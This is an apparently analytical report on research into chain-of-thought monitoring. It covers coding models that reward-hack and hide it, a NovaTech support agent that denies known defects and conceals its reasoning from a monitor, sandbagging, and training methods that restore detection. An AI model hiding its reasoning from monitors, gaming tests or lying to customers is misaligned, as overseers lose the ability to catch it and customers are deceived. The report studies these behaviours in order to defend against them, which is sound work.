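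A model can misbehave less often while a monitor catches a smaller share of the misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The test measured how often a subtle influence in the context led a model to switch to a different software library. During that training, switching fell from 41% of runs to 22%, but the share of switches the monitor detected fell from 75% to 25%. Undetected switches therefore rose from about 10% of runs to about 17%. The paper treats these results as illustrative because the samples were small, and a second model showed no such loss of detection.

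The abstract's claim of "most or all" is hard to check for the coding task because the October paper doesn't report recall before the damage. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* provides a rough baseline from a similar model trained only to pass the visible tests. That model hacked just as much, but its chain of thought usually disclosed the hacks, and the monitor must have caught more than 90% of them. Relative to that baseline, the rise in recall from 1.4% to 37.4% recovers about 40% of the loss.

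### False alarms

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was about 77% (369 of 477 flags) at ε = 0.4 and about 23% (132 of 567) without the constraint. An overseer reviewing flags from the unconstrained model would find about three false alarms for every real hack.

This difference is partly because the unconstrained model wrote fewer hacks, and precision falls when hacks are rarer. If its hacking rate had also been 26.6%, precision would have been about 50%. Some of the false alarms may also matter less than others. About three quarters of the model's non-hacks failed the visible tests, so a developer would reject them anyway. Some of these may have been failed attempts to cheat, in which case flagging them was reasonable.

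The next table adds the other budgets.

| Training | Undetected hacks, share of all programs | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85% | 75% | 49% |
| ε = 0.2 | 32% | 83% | 61% |
| ε = 0.4 | 17% | 77% | 67% |
| ε = 0.5 | 13% | 37% | 63% |
| ε = 1 | 17% | 67% | 71% |
| No constraint | 5% | 23% | 67% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the full method makes the monitor more useful than training without the constraint does. Balanced accuracy doesn't support this, since it is 67% in both cases and highest at ε = 1. Their conclusion depends on giving false alarms a lot of weight, which is reasonable when hacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 programs were hacks, a monitor with the error rates for ε = 0.4 would catch about 37 of them and raise 386 false alarms. With the error rates for the unconstrained model, it would catch about 55 and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms.

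The stronger argument for the constraint is that it preserves the model's ability to write working code. Nearly 70% of the unconstrained model's programs failed even the visible tests, so its low rate of undetected hacks would be of little use to anyone who needed the programs to work.

### Swapping the reasoning between two models

The recovered model writes more than four times as many correct programs as the starting model. It may have learned to write better code after the same kind of reasoning, or it may have learned to write reasoning that leads to better code. Anwar and colleagues separated the two by making each model continue from the other's reasoning:

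1. The starting model writes a CoT and a program for each of the 192 held-out problems.
2. The recovered model does the same.
3. The recovered model receives the starting model's CoTs, unchanged, and writes only the programs.
4. The starting model receives the recovered model's CoTs and writes only the programs.

They repeated this for every recovered model at ε = 0.4 and for the three unconstrained models. The table gives the share of correct programs for each combination.

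| Reasoning written by | Code written by | Trained at ε = 0.4 | Trained without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Starting model | Trained model | 10.8 ± 1.0% | 12.3 ± 1.4% |
| Trained model | Starting model | 47.6 ± 2.3% | 25.9 ± 7.8% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 48.2 ± 1.6% | 22.4 ± 11.9% |

The starting model wrote correct code 12.0% of the time after its own reasoning and 47.6% of the time after the recovered model's reasoning. The recovered model scored 48.2% after that same reasoning, only 0.6 ± 1.1 points higher, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the reasoning.

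This result supports replacement, in which the model changes both its reasoning and its behaviour. The starting model could already write correct programs from reasoning like that in the new CoTs, but it rarely produced such reasoning itself. Under revelation alone, the new CoTs would have stated plans to hack, and the starting model would have kept hacking after reading them. If the recovered model had invented a private code, the starting model could not have followed it.

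The drop in hacking also comes through the CoT. When the starting model wrote programs after the recovered model's CoTs, 74.3% passed the visible tests and 47.6% passed all the tests, so 26.7% were hacks. That is close to the recovered models' own rate of 26.6% in the main evaluation, and far below the starting model's original rate of 86%.

The close match between 47.6% and 48.2% is partly due to the constraint, which penalizes any change in the programs that follow a given CoT. The match shows that the constraint worked. But the constraint doesn't prevent the recovered model from drafting the whole program in its CoT, and a similar match could occur if both models then copied that draft. Anwar and colleagues don't report how often these CoTs contained draft code.

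With the unconstrained models' reasoning held fixed, changing which model wrote the code made no clear difference. The trained models did 3.4 ± 7.3 points worse than the starting model. Their weakness was mainly in the reasoning. When the starting model wrote code after that reasoning, it solved only 25.9% of problems and passed the visible tests 39.7% of the time.

This is somewhat surprising, because the constraint applies to the program's tokens and not to the reasoning. One plausible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the controller shifts weight away from the MI reward whenever the programs start to drift. That would also slow the changes to the reasoning and keep it closer to text the model can use.

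The second row of the table, which the paper discusses less, is a reason for caution. Given the starting model's reasoning, the recovered model wrote correct code only 10.8% of the time, no better than before. Post-training changed which reasoning the model writes but barely changed how it responds to the old reasoning. If later training or an unusual prompt brought back the old style of reasoning, the hacking would probably return too. Anwar and colleagues say the effects of further post-training and renewed pressure to evade a monitor still need to be tested.

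### Repaired monitoring or repaired behaviour?

The experiment improved both monitorability and alignment, but alignment more. The distinction matters for predicting how the method would affect another model, though a developer who cares only about how many bad programs go undetected may not mind which improvement reduced that number.

Open hacking could have earned as much MI reward as honest code. The model probably learned to write honest code because that was easier for it, since a 7-billion-parameter model can solve most MBPP problems. On problems too hard to solve honestly, the same training might produce a model that hacks as often as before and says so. That model would be easier to monitor but no better aligned, and any safety benefit would depend on someone acting on the flags.

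The method is a poor substitute for a good reward when the goal is correct code. Training on all three tests worked much better in the researchers' earlier work, although the two experiments started from different models. The method is more interesting where no reliable test exists. MBPP has reliable tests, which make the effect easy to measure, but results on it can't show how well a developer would do without such tests.

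The change in behaviour also makes it harder to tell how much the reasoning improved. The recovered model hacks different problems from the starting model, and some hacks may be easier to spot than others. A fairer comparison would measure recall only on problems that both models hack. Anwar and colleagues don't report this comparison for the coding task. In their conclusion, they leave open how far a developer could control monitorability and behaviour separately.

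## Third test: a support agent that denies known defects

In the coding test, the model had learned to hide its hacks because hiding them earned reward. Anwar and colleagues also tried their method on a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from documents in its training data to conceal things, without being rewarded for it.

This model plays a customer-support agent for NovaTech, a fictional technology company. Its system prompt, which customers don't see, contains internal engineering records. A customer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a router has a known fault. If the records describe the fault, the truthful answer is yes.

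Before recovery training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of such rollouts, and a CoT monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Afterwards it denied the defect in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Most of the improvement in oversight here came from more revealing reasoning, whereas on the coding task most came from better behaviour.

### Concealment learned from documents

The setup comes from *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads To CoT Obfuscation*, preliminary results that Haskins, Chughtai and Engels posted in March 2026. They trained models on synthetic documents generated for the experiment. Some documents led the models to deny product defects. Others, about CoT monitoring, led the models to reason less openly while still denying the defects. The documents contained no examples of concealed reasoning, and no reward was applied to the CoT. Researchers call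 this out-of-context generalisation, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to facts in its training text without seeing the new behaviour demonstrated.

In later, fuller results, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found the effect in all eight models they tested. They compared each "monitor-aware" model with a control trained only on documents about the behaviour. For GPT-OSS-120B, undetected denials rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of responses in scenarios with a defect. A judge model classified 93.8% of the control's CoTs as possible only in a scenario with a real defect, compared with 38.4% of the monitor-aware model's.

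Reasoning also helped the model deceive. The monitor-aware model denied a real defect in 37.7% of all its responses when it could reason first, and in 16.6% when it couldn't. A method that rewards only the CoT could therefore plausibly change the answers too.

Concealment was weaker on a harder task, where the model had to write a full command to leak credentials. Detection fell by only 7.4% on the turns where it did so, probably because the model needed to write out more of its reasoning. It can much more easily give a customer a one-word answer without revealing its reasons.

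It is less clear why the models' reasoning became less open. Haskins and colleagues say that some of the models may simply have learned to avoid certain concepts. One LessWrong commenter suggests that the model might believe outsiders can read its CoT and therefore apply a rule against disclosing internal information there too. Under either explanation, the customer gets a false answer. Haskins and colleagues also caution that their documents exposed the models to a far higher concentration of facts about monitoring than ordinary training data would. They say the results show that such concealment can emerge, not that it is likely in today's models.

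### Recovery on new scenarios

Anwar and colleagues reproduced the concealing model from the published documents, but failed to do the same with two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to deny defects but not to hide its reasoning, and Llama-70B didn't learn to deny them at all. The recovery result therefore comes from a single starting model.

They post-trained this model on 800 scenarios for 700 steps, with a divergence budget (ε) of 0.4, and held out another 200 scenarios for evaluation, 107 of which involve a defect. The model responded four times to each held-out scenario, which gave 428 rollouts with a defect and 372 without. They gave the monitor, Qwen3-32B, the customer's question and the CoT but not the answer.

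The table gives results for scenarios with a defect, with worst-case figures in brackets. In the worst-case figures, a scenario counts as a denial if any of its four responses denies the defect, and as a disclosure only if all four disclose it. For recall, a scenario counts as caught only if the monitor catches every denial in it.

| | Original model | Concealing model | Recovered, ε = 0.4 | Recovered, no constraint |
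|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 0.7% (0.9%) | 55.6% (91.6%) | 24.5% (43.0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Refusals and evasions | 0.5% (1.9%) | 27.1% (63.6%) | 0.8% (2.8%) | 0% (0%) |
| Disclosures | 98.8% (97.2%) | 17.3% (1.9%) | 74.6% (56.1%) | 100% (100%) |
| Monitor recall on denials | 0% (0%) | 39.5% (21.4%) | 93.1% (84.9%) | No denials |

The original model's recall of zero is based on only three denials, so it means little.

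With the constraint, disclosure rose by 57 percentage points. Slightly more than half of that rise came from fewer denials, and the rest from fewer refusals and evasive answers. But a customer who asked the same question four times would still get at least one denial for 43% of the defects.

### Most of the gain came from detection

Among rollouts with a defect, the share with an undetected denial fell from about 34% to about 2%. Fewer denials alone, with the monitor catching the same share of them as before, would have lowered the figure to about 15%, and better detection alone would have lowered it to about 4%.

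Recall can rise simply because the hard-to-detect cases disappear. To check this, Anwar and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which the model gave at least one denial both before and after training. Recall on these rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, almost exactly as much as in the full set. This is good evidence that the reasoning behind denials became more revealing in the same scenarios. The monitor's false-positive rate also fell, from 9.4% to 0.8%.

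The control model from Haskins and colleagues gives a rough baseline for monitorability before the damage. Their monitor caught about 96% of its denials. A recall of 93.1% is close to that, so "most or all" fairly describes how much detection recovered, although the two studies trained their models separately. Behaviour recovered less, with disclosure regaining about 70% of what it had lost.

It is unknown whether the recovered model can no longer conceal or has only stopped doing so. Haskins and colleagues found that, across their eight models, those better at shaping their CoT on request also concealed more, with a correlation of 0.80. Anwar and colleagues report no controllability test for the support agent.

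### Denials fell, then rose again

The next table shows the recovery at ε = 0.4. The ranges are one standard error across runs, and the last column is calculated from the average denial rate and recall.

| Step | Denials | Disclosures | Monitor recall | Undetected denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 17.3% | 39.5% | 34% |
| 100 | 54.2 ± 2.1% | 28.2 ± 2.2% | 42.3 ± 2.5% | 31% |
| 200 | 47.9 ± 7.2% | 46.3 ± 8.4% | 54.1 ± 1.8% | 22% |
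| 300 | 35.3 ± 11.2% | 61.8 ± 12.0% | 64.0 ± 1.8% | 13% |
| 400 | 25.5 ± 5.1% | 72.9 ± 6.3% | 77.4 ± 7.3% | 6% |
| 500 | 14.1 ± 3.6% | 85.5 ± 4.0% | 85.0 ± 0.5% | 2% |
| 600 | 19.0 ± 1.1% | 80.3 ± 1.1% | 91.5 ± 0.8% | 2% |
| 700 | 24.5 ± 11.2% | 74.6 ± 12.0% | 93.1 ± 1.6% | 2% |

Denials were lowest at step 500 and then rose by about 10 points. Recall kept rising, so undetected denials stayed at about 2%. The last 200 steps made little difference for an overseer who acts on every flag, but they made the model worse for a customer with no such overseer.

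The rise is uncertain because the runs differ so much by step 700. The paper doesn't state how many runs it averages. If there were two, one ended with about 13% denials and the other with about 36%.

One possible reason for the rise is that the mutual information (MI) reward doesn't favour the truth. Suppose that 10 of the 16 rollouts in a group disclose the defect and 6 deny it, and that every CoT makes its own answer certain. Before division by length, each denial earns ln(16/6), or about 0.98, while each disclosure earns ln(16/10), or about 0.47. The rarer answer earns more because its CoT sets it apart from more of the group. The cap on high rewards removes this advantage only if the rarer answer makes up less than a quarter of the group. So once most rollouts disclosed the defect, a denial planned openly in the CoT could have earned more than a disclosure. Anwar and colleagues don't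 discuss or test this.

A developer could avoid the rise by stopping at step 500, but would need labelled denials to know to stop then.

### When the constraint holds back recovery

Training without the constraint gave the best result here, with every defect disclosed. On the coding task, the same training had left the model writing few working programs. Anwar and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the choice of reference policy probably accounts for much of it. The constraint keeps the answers that follow a given CoT close to those of the reference policy, which here is the model that conceals defects.

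Suppose a CoT cites the record of a defect, and the concealing model would answer yes after that CoT only 20% of the time. If the trained model always answers yes after it, the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, ten times the budget of 0.4. The divergence would stay within budget only if the concealing model answered yes at least 71% of the time after the same reasoning. The constraint therefore penalises an honest answer if the reference policy would have lied at that point.

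The trained model can still become honest under this constraint by writing reasoning that would lead even the concealing model to say yes, for example by ending with a clear statement that the answer is yes. But the constraint can slow the change, because the controller reduces the weight on the MI reward whenever the answers drift too far. That may have left many scenarios with a mixture of denials and disclosures, in which the reward can favour denials. Without the constraint, training may have passed quickly through this stage to one where nearly every rollout disclosed the defect.

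The NovaTech task also relied less on abilities the model could lose, because a correct answer is one word and the prompt contains the necessary facts. Writing a correct program requires many decisions, and the constraint helped preserve the model's ability to make them.

The constraint is therefore most useful when the starting model's responses are worth preserving, which a developer may not know in advance. A developer who has a checkpoint from before the concealment began, and can identify it, could use that as the reference policy. Anwar and colleagues didn't try this, and they report only one budget for this task.

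The evidence for the unconstrained model's perfect score is also incomplete, because the paper doesn't report how often any of the models answered yes in the 93 scenarios without a defect, where the truthful answer is no. A model that answered yes to every question would also disclose 100% of defects and deny none. The monitor's 100% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the monitor detects denials of real defects, not false claims that a defect exists.

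### The same question before and after recovery

Anwar and colleagues print ten questions, each with responses from the original, concealing and recovered models. One customer asks whether a known outage is stopping NovaTech's SmartHome Hub from connecting to the cloud.

- **Original model:** The CoT notes that the internal data records an outage, with about 11.6% of devices failing to stay connected. It concludes that the answer should be yes, and the model answers yes.
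- **Concealing model:** The CoT never mentions the outage. It begins with a rule against disclosing internal assessments, then says to answer no if there is no public advisory. It ends with a plan to "output a one-word answer" without choosing the word. The model answers no.
- **Recovered model:** The CoT cites the incident by its reference number and says that the answer should be yes because the records document it. It ends with "Final answer: Yes", and the model answers yes.

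The concealing model's CoT gives a monitor some reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that there is a defect or that the model will deny it. However, in another example, about a privacy leak, the same model wrote in its CoT that an internal report confirmed the leak and then planned to answer no.

The recovered model discloses the defect in all ten examples, so they illustrate replacement. None shows its reasoning when it still denies a defect, although the rise in recall depends on those cases.

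All ten of the recovered model's CoTs also end by stating the answer, as do nine of the original model's (the tenth is blank). Most of the concealing model's CoTs don't commit to an answer, and this difference alone would raise the MI. Anwar and colleagues count greater consistency between CoT and output as support for their approach, but some of that consistency here may come from the CoT's last line.

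The monitor's results are better evidence than the MI, because a stated "no" is also the honest answer when there is no defect, so it isn't enough to identify a lie. To catch 93% of denials with so few false alarms, the monitor probably needed other signs in the CoT that the model knew about the defect. This assumes that the recovered model still usually says no when there is no defect, which the missing figures would confirm or refute. A more direct test would delete the stated answer from each CoT and run the monitor again. If recall stayed high, the rest of the reasoning would be enough for the monitor to catch most lies.

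## Tests on models whose reasoning had not been damaged

The three recovery experiments started from models whose reasoning had been damaged by earlier training, but most developers would start from an undamaged model. Anwar and colleagues report that their training stage helps these models too. It made unsafe responses easier to predict and led more CoTs to contain at least one passage that changes the answer. It also slightly raised a judge model's scores for legibility and coverage.

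The evidence is strongest for prediction, though it comes from one small test. The gains in influence and in judged scores are small, and longer reasoning could explain much of them.

### Predicting a refusal from unfinished reasoning

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) introduced the prediction test in a study of open reasoning models. Developers had built these models by training safety-tuned models further on maths and science problems, which makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their CoTs often contain conflicting signs of whether the model will refuse. In one example, a model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave the instructions.

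For this test, Chan and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 450 from SORRY-Bench. The model writes a CoT for each request, and the researchers cut it off after every sentence and have the model respond from each cut. An automatic evaluator labels each response safe (a refusal) or unsafe. A predictor then predicts the label from the request and the partial CoT, without seeing the response.

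A CoT monitor makes this guess by reading the text, while an activation probe uses the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each token. The probe takes the activations at the last token of the partial CoT, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a yes or no. It takes very little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples to learn the weights.

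Chan and colleagues found that the probe did better than every text-reading monitor they tried. On StrongREJECT, a probe on one 7-billion-parameter model recognised refusals with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 69%, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1-nano. Graduate students also did worse than the probe. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the CoT.

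### Better prediction on all three benchmarks

Anwar and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. They trained a separate copy on each benchmark for 100 updates, with a divergence budget (ε) of 1, and tested it on held-out prompts from the same benchmark. The reward used no safety labels or monitor verdicts. The two monitors, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, received the request and the partial CoT but no examples.

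Unsafe responses fell from 25.7% to 19.0% on HarmBench and from 31.1% to 22.4% on StrongREJECT. They stayed about the same on SORRY-Bench, at 21.9% before and 22.8% after. The next table shows how well each predictor did before and after training. Its last two columns were calculated for this report from the paper's other figures, assuming that the unsafe rates and the prediction scores describe the same responses.

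| Benchmark | Predictor | F1 for refusals | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe responses caught | Refusals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1-nano | 61.6% → 76.7% | 60.5% → 70.2% | 72% → 74% | 51% → 34% |
| HarmBench | Qwen monitor | 63.0% → 82.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 78% → 76% | 51% → 27% |
| HarmBench | Probe | 80.3% → 87.4% | 71.4% → 80.2% | 68% → 79% | 26% → 19% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4.1-nano | 66.9% → 74.0% | 64.1% → 67.4% | 71% → 71% | 43% → 36% |
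| StrongREJECT | Qwen monitor | 68.5% → 75.7% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 79% → 83% | 43% → 36% |
| StrongREJECT | Probe | 80.0% → 81.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% | 74% → 82% | 25% → 28% |
| SORRY-Bench | GPT-4.1-nano | 68.2% → 72.5% | 61.3% → 66.1% | 66% → 70% | 43% → 38% |
| SORRY-Bench | Qwen monitor | 64.5% → 71.3% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 79% → 81% | 50% → 42% |
| SORRY-Bench | Probe | 79.9% → 83.0% | 68.5% → 73.6% | 64% → 70% | 27% → 23% |

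Both reported measures, F1 and balanced accuracy, rose for every predictor on every benchmark. Balanced accuracy is more reliable because, on HarmBench before training, a monitor that called every response safe would have had an F1 of about 85%, higher than any of the three predictors.

For the two monitors, most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. The Qwen monitor wrongly flagged about half of the refusals on HarmBench before training and about a quarter afterwards, but it caught a slightly smaller share of the unsafe responses. The unsafe responses it missed fell only from about 5.6% to about 4.6% of all responses, entirely because the model refused more often. The probe caught a larger share of unsafe responses after training, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

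The probe was still the best predictor after training. The Qwen monitor, which reads only text, did about as well on the trained model's CoTs as the probe had on the original model. Before training, that accuracy had required access to the model's internals.

### Why SORRY-Bench matters

The trained model also refused more often on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. This could explain some of the improvement in prediction on those benchmarks. For example, the model might now firmly refuse requests on which it used to waver, leaving only cases that are easier to predict.

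The SORRY-Bench results make that explanation less likely. The model gave unsafe responses about as often as before training, yet balanced accuracy rose by about 5 points for all three predictors. Prediction can therefore improve without the model becoming safer overall. The model may still have changed which requests it answers, even though the overall rate stayed about the same. For the customer-support agent, the paper reports results for only those requests that drew unsafe responses both before and after training, but it doesn't do this for SORRY-Bench.

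SORRY-Bench also shows that a developer can't count on this training to reduce harmful behaviour, since the reward doesn't favour refusals over open compliance.

### Limits of the safety test

The original and trained models each wrote their own CoTs and responses to the same held-out requests, so the test can't separate clearer reasoning from other changes in the model. Two such changes could raise the scores even if the reasoning were no clearer.

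The trained model may have become more consistent in how it responds to each request. If it now always refuses one request and always answers another, a predictor could do better from the request alone. A monitor given only the request would measure this, but Anwar and colleagues don't report one. They report that prediction improved at almost every position they checked in the CoT, from the first sentence to the last. An improvement after one sentence could mean that the model states its decision early, or that the request alone now determines the decision.

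The trained model may also settle on its response earlier in the CoT. Suppose that after a certain partial CoT the original model refuses 60% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 60% of the time. If the trained model refuses 95% of the time after the same text, the limit rises to 95%, although the text is no more explicit than before. This would make prediction easier for both the monitors and the probe. An overseer could act on a partial CoT with more confidence, but this is different from the model explaining itself better. Sampling several responses from each partial CoT would show how much of the gain comes from the model settling earlier.

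The sample is also small. All the results come from one split of each benchmark into training and test prompts, and the pooled scores have no error margins. All three predictors on a benchmark judge the same responses, so the table's 18 improvements are not independent.

In these tests, thinking stopped at 500 tokens. Chan and colleagues found that a probe could predict a response up to 50 sentences before the model gave it, and that their results held for longer thinking budgets. Anwar and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from training also hold for longer budgets. An agent that works for hours may decide to do something harmful long after its first 500 tokens.

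All three benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the false alarms in the table are refusals that the monitor wrongly flagged as compliance. The results don't show how often a monitor would flag ordinary, harmless work, or whether the trained model refuses more harmless requests. Each copy was tested only on the benchmark it was trained on.

Even with these limits, the figures show that after training, both text monitors and a probe could better predict which harmful requests this model would refuse. The figures don't support the broader claim that text monitors catch more harmful responses.

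### Does the written reasoning change the answer?

A CoT can predict an answer without having influenced it, because the model may settle on the answer as soon as it reads the question and then write an argument for it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tests for influence by resampling. The paper has a model write a CoT and an answer, cuts the CoT after some step, and has the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original answer estimates how likely that answer was at that point. If the share is much higher after a step than before it, the step influenced the answer.

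In a geometry problem from the paper, a model wrote two sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first check changed nothing, but the second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two sentences look equally important on the page.

Anwar and colleagues adapted this test by cutting each CoT before the first sentence, at every eighth sentence, and at the end, then comparing the probability of the final answer between neighbouring cuts. They call the text between two cuts a consequential span if that probability changed by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence.

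For example, suppose a CoT ends in answer C. The model reaches C in 16 of 32 attempts when it continues from the cut after sentence 16, and in 26 of 32 when it continues from the cut after sentence 24. These counts imply a probability of about 96% that the true change exceeds 10 percentage points, so sentences 17 to 24 are a consequential span. If the second count had been 25, the probability would have been about 93% and the span would not have qualified. The test therefore misses many moderate effects.

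Trace coverage is the share of CoTs with at least one consequential span. Span density is the share of all tested spans that are consequential. Longer CoTs contain more spans, so each CoT has more chances to count towards coverage. But if a model spreads the same argument over more sentences, density falls even though the argument matters as much as before.

### Small gains and much longer reasoning

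Anwar and colleagues ran the test on two sets of questions. The first, SCRUPLES, contains real anecdotes whose writers ask an online community whether they behaved badly. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the compression experiment, judged 100 of them, with and without a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong. It did this before and after 50 steps of monitorability post-training on 1,000 other anecdotes. They used the second set, GPQA-Diamond, to test both the original GPT-OSS-120B and the version that had been through 200 steps of compression. Brackets give 95% intervals.

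| Test and model | Trace coverage | Span density | Mean sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUPLES, no cue: original | 15.0% [8.0 to 22.0] | 7.3% [3.9 to 10.9] | 32.7 |
| SCRUPLES, no cue: post-trained | 18.0% [11.0 to 26.0] | 4.3% [2.4 to 6.3] | 61.4 |
| SCRUPLES, cue: original | 24.0% [16.0 to 33.0] | 8.6% [5.5 to 11.9] | 34.6 |
| SCRUPLES, cue: post-trained | 32.0% [23.0 to 41.0] | 5.9% [4.0 to 8.0] | 77.8 |
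| GPQA: original | 41.9% [34.8 to 49.0] | 29.0% [24.3 to 33.3] | 70.8 |
| GPQA: post-trained, ε = 0.5 | 43.4% [36.4 to 50.5] | 27.1% [22.9 to 31.0] | 80.6 |
| GPQA: post-trained, ε = 1 | 45.5% [38.4 to 52.5] | 27.7% [23.7 to 31.5] | 114.5 |
| GPQA: compressed | 37.4% [30.8 to 43.9] | 26.4% [21.7 to 31.1] | 24.1 |
| GPQA: compressed, post-trained, ε = 0.5 | 40.9% [34.3 to 48.0] | 32.5% [27.2 to 37.5] | 31.6 |
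| GPQA: compressed, post-trained, ε = 1 | 41.9% [34.8 to 49.0] | 30.7% [26.0 to 35.2] | 34.8 |

Coverage rose slightly in every comparison. For the original GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 83 of the 198 questions to 86 or 90, depending on the budget. On SCRUPLES, comparing the same anecdotes before and after training gives an interval for the change of −3 to 10 points without the cue and 0 to 16 points with it, and both intervals include zero.

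The CoTs on SCRUPLES also roughly doubled in length, so with the cue, the average CoT had about 5 spans to test before training and about 10 afterwards. If 1% of spans passed the test by chance, the extra spans alone would add nearly 4 points to coverage, about half of the observed 8-point gain. In simulations from *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a similar rule, applied to each pair of neighbouring steps, found an effect in 14–25% of CoTs where nothing changed, and it did worst on the longest ones. Anwar and colleagues make far fewer comparisons per CoT because their spans are eight sentences long, so their error rate should be lower. The original paper avoids most of the problem by pooling results from many neighbouring cuts before it looks for a jump.

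The researchers also disclose that they chose the 50-step model after seeing how training continued. By step 100, the average CoT had grown to 109 sentences without the cue and 135 with it, three to four times the original length. The SCRUPLES results therefore come from a favourable stopping point, before the CoT had grown this long.

The cue was meant to show what happens when something in the prompt pushes the model towards an answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, a similar cue raised a small Qwen model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%, and the share of its CoTs with a consequential step (coverage) fell from 58% to 15%. The cue here had less effect on GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the suggested answer 18% of the time without it and 29% with it. The model's coverage was higher with the cue than without. After post-training, it gave the suggested answer 30% of the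 time with the cue, so the gain in coverage with the cue didn't come from following it more often. But the experiment can't show whether post-training would make reasoning matter again in a model whose answer the cue determines.

The compressed model provides somewhat better evidence. Both coverage and density rose, and density doesn't grow just because there are more spans to test. Density also rose with a threshold of 5 or 15 points instead of 10, although these checks reuse the same continuations. The intervals still overlap, and as with the judged scores for this model, further training without a length penalty might have had the same effect.

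For undamaged models, the claim that post-training makes reasoning more consequential is plausible but not established. Higher coverage also isn't always a sign of better reasoning. If a model is already likely to give the right answer before it reasons, its CoT has little left to decide, while a model that abandons a good answer and then returns to it produces consequential spans both times. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, letting a small Qwen model think at length made it more accurate, but most of that gain coincided with an increase in problems where the right answer was already likely before the reasoning began. The CoT of more capable models may therefore have less influence on their answers to the same questions without the models having become less honest.

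### Important steps are hard to recognise

The remaining claim, that judges score the reasoning of undamaged models more highly, rests on very small differences. For the original GPT-OSS-120B, the mean score (from 0 to 4) rose by at most 0.05 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.01 on MMLU-Pro and AIME. The median CoT grew by 5–9% at the smaller budget and by 26–44% at the larger one. On AIME, the worst-case score fell slightly at both budgets. These scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement, and the longer CoTs could explain the small gains.

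A judge's score is also a poor guide to which steps influenced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* resampled a small Qwen model's reasoning on maths problems and found that only about 2% of steps were consequential. It then asked language models to pick out those steps from the text. The best judge did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the highest possible given the noise in the measurements.

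Training models specifically for this task helped, mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most influential, 55–60% were consequential when the CoT's answer was wrong, but only 8–16% were when it was right. Part of this difference may be superficial, because the decisive step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. The result also held for a larger Qwen model.

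This matters little if a monitor only has to predict the output, but it matters more if a developer wants to correct the reasoning behind a bad decision or check that a stated reason was the real one.

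## Training models to say what influenced them

The mutual information (MI) reward favours reasoning that predicts the output in general, so a model can earn it without mentioning the one influence a developer cares about, such as a hint in the prompt. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this more directly by adding known influences to prompts and training models to describe the part each one played in the answer.

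This Yale University group tried three training methods on three open models, and average monitorability scores rose in nearly every comparison. The gains were large for one model and modest for the other two. The reinforcement learning version also rewards a model for misbehaving if it discloses the misbehavior.

### Tasks with and without an added influence

The training data consist of 3,810 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is an ordinary task, and the other is the same task with extra text, which the researchers call an intervention. Each intervention is meant to make a particular response, called the target outcome, more likely.

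| Intervention | Pairs | Example of the added text | Target outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual evidence | 636 | A further finding from a newborn's examination | The diagnosis it supports |
| Answer cue | 1,284 | A user's tentative guess that the answer is 50 | The suggested answer |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 1,606 | A fictional test penalises expertise and asks for a wrong answer | Any valid but incorrect answer |
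| Deception | 284 | Admitting to breaking the treadmill would be embarrassing | A denial of responsibility |

Language models wrote and checked much of this material, without independent review by human experts. The researchers tested on twelve tasks from MonitorBench, a separate benchmark. They excluded MonitorBench's source datasets from training, but the tasks cover the same twelve categories as the training data. The results therefore show whether disclosure extends to new questions, but not whether it extends to new kinds of influence.

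### Learning from a guided copy

In the first method, guided fine-tuning, a copy of the model shows the original how to explain itself:

1. A frozen copy of the model receives the prompt with the intervention, plus private guidance on what to explain. For a user's guess at a maths answer, the guidance asks the copy to show the decisive calculation and say whether it relied on the guess, used it as a check or ignored it.
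2. Another language model discards or lightly edits responses that explain the influence unclearly, contradict their own answer or mention the private guidance. Its edits may not change the answer or the decision behind it.
3. The model being trained learns to write the remaining responses from the ordinary prompt, without the guidance.

The guidance doesn't require the copy to follow the intervention, and a response that openly rejects the intervention can stay in the training set. A response with a wrong answer can also stay if its explanation is clear and consistent.

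This method trains on fixed examples that may differ from what the model would write. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the model write its own rollouts. The frozen copy then computes next-token probabilities at every position in each rollout, once with the private guidance and once without. The training target is a weighted mixture of the two distributions.

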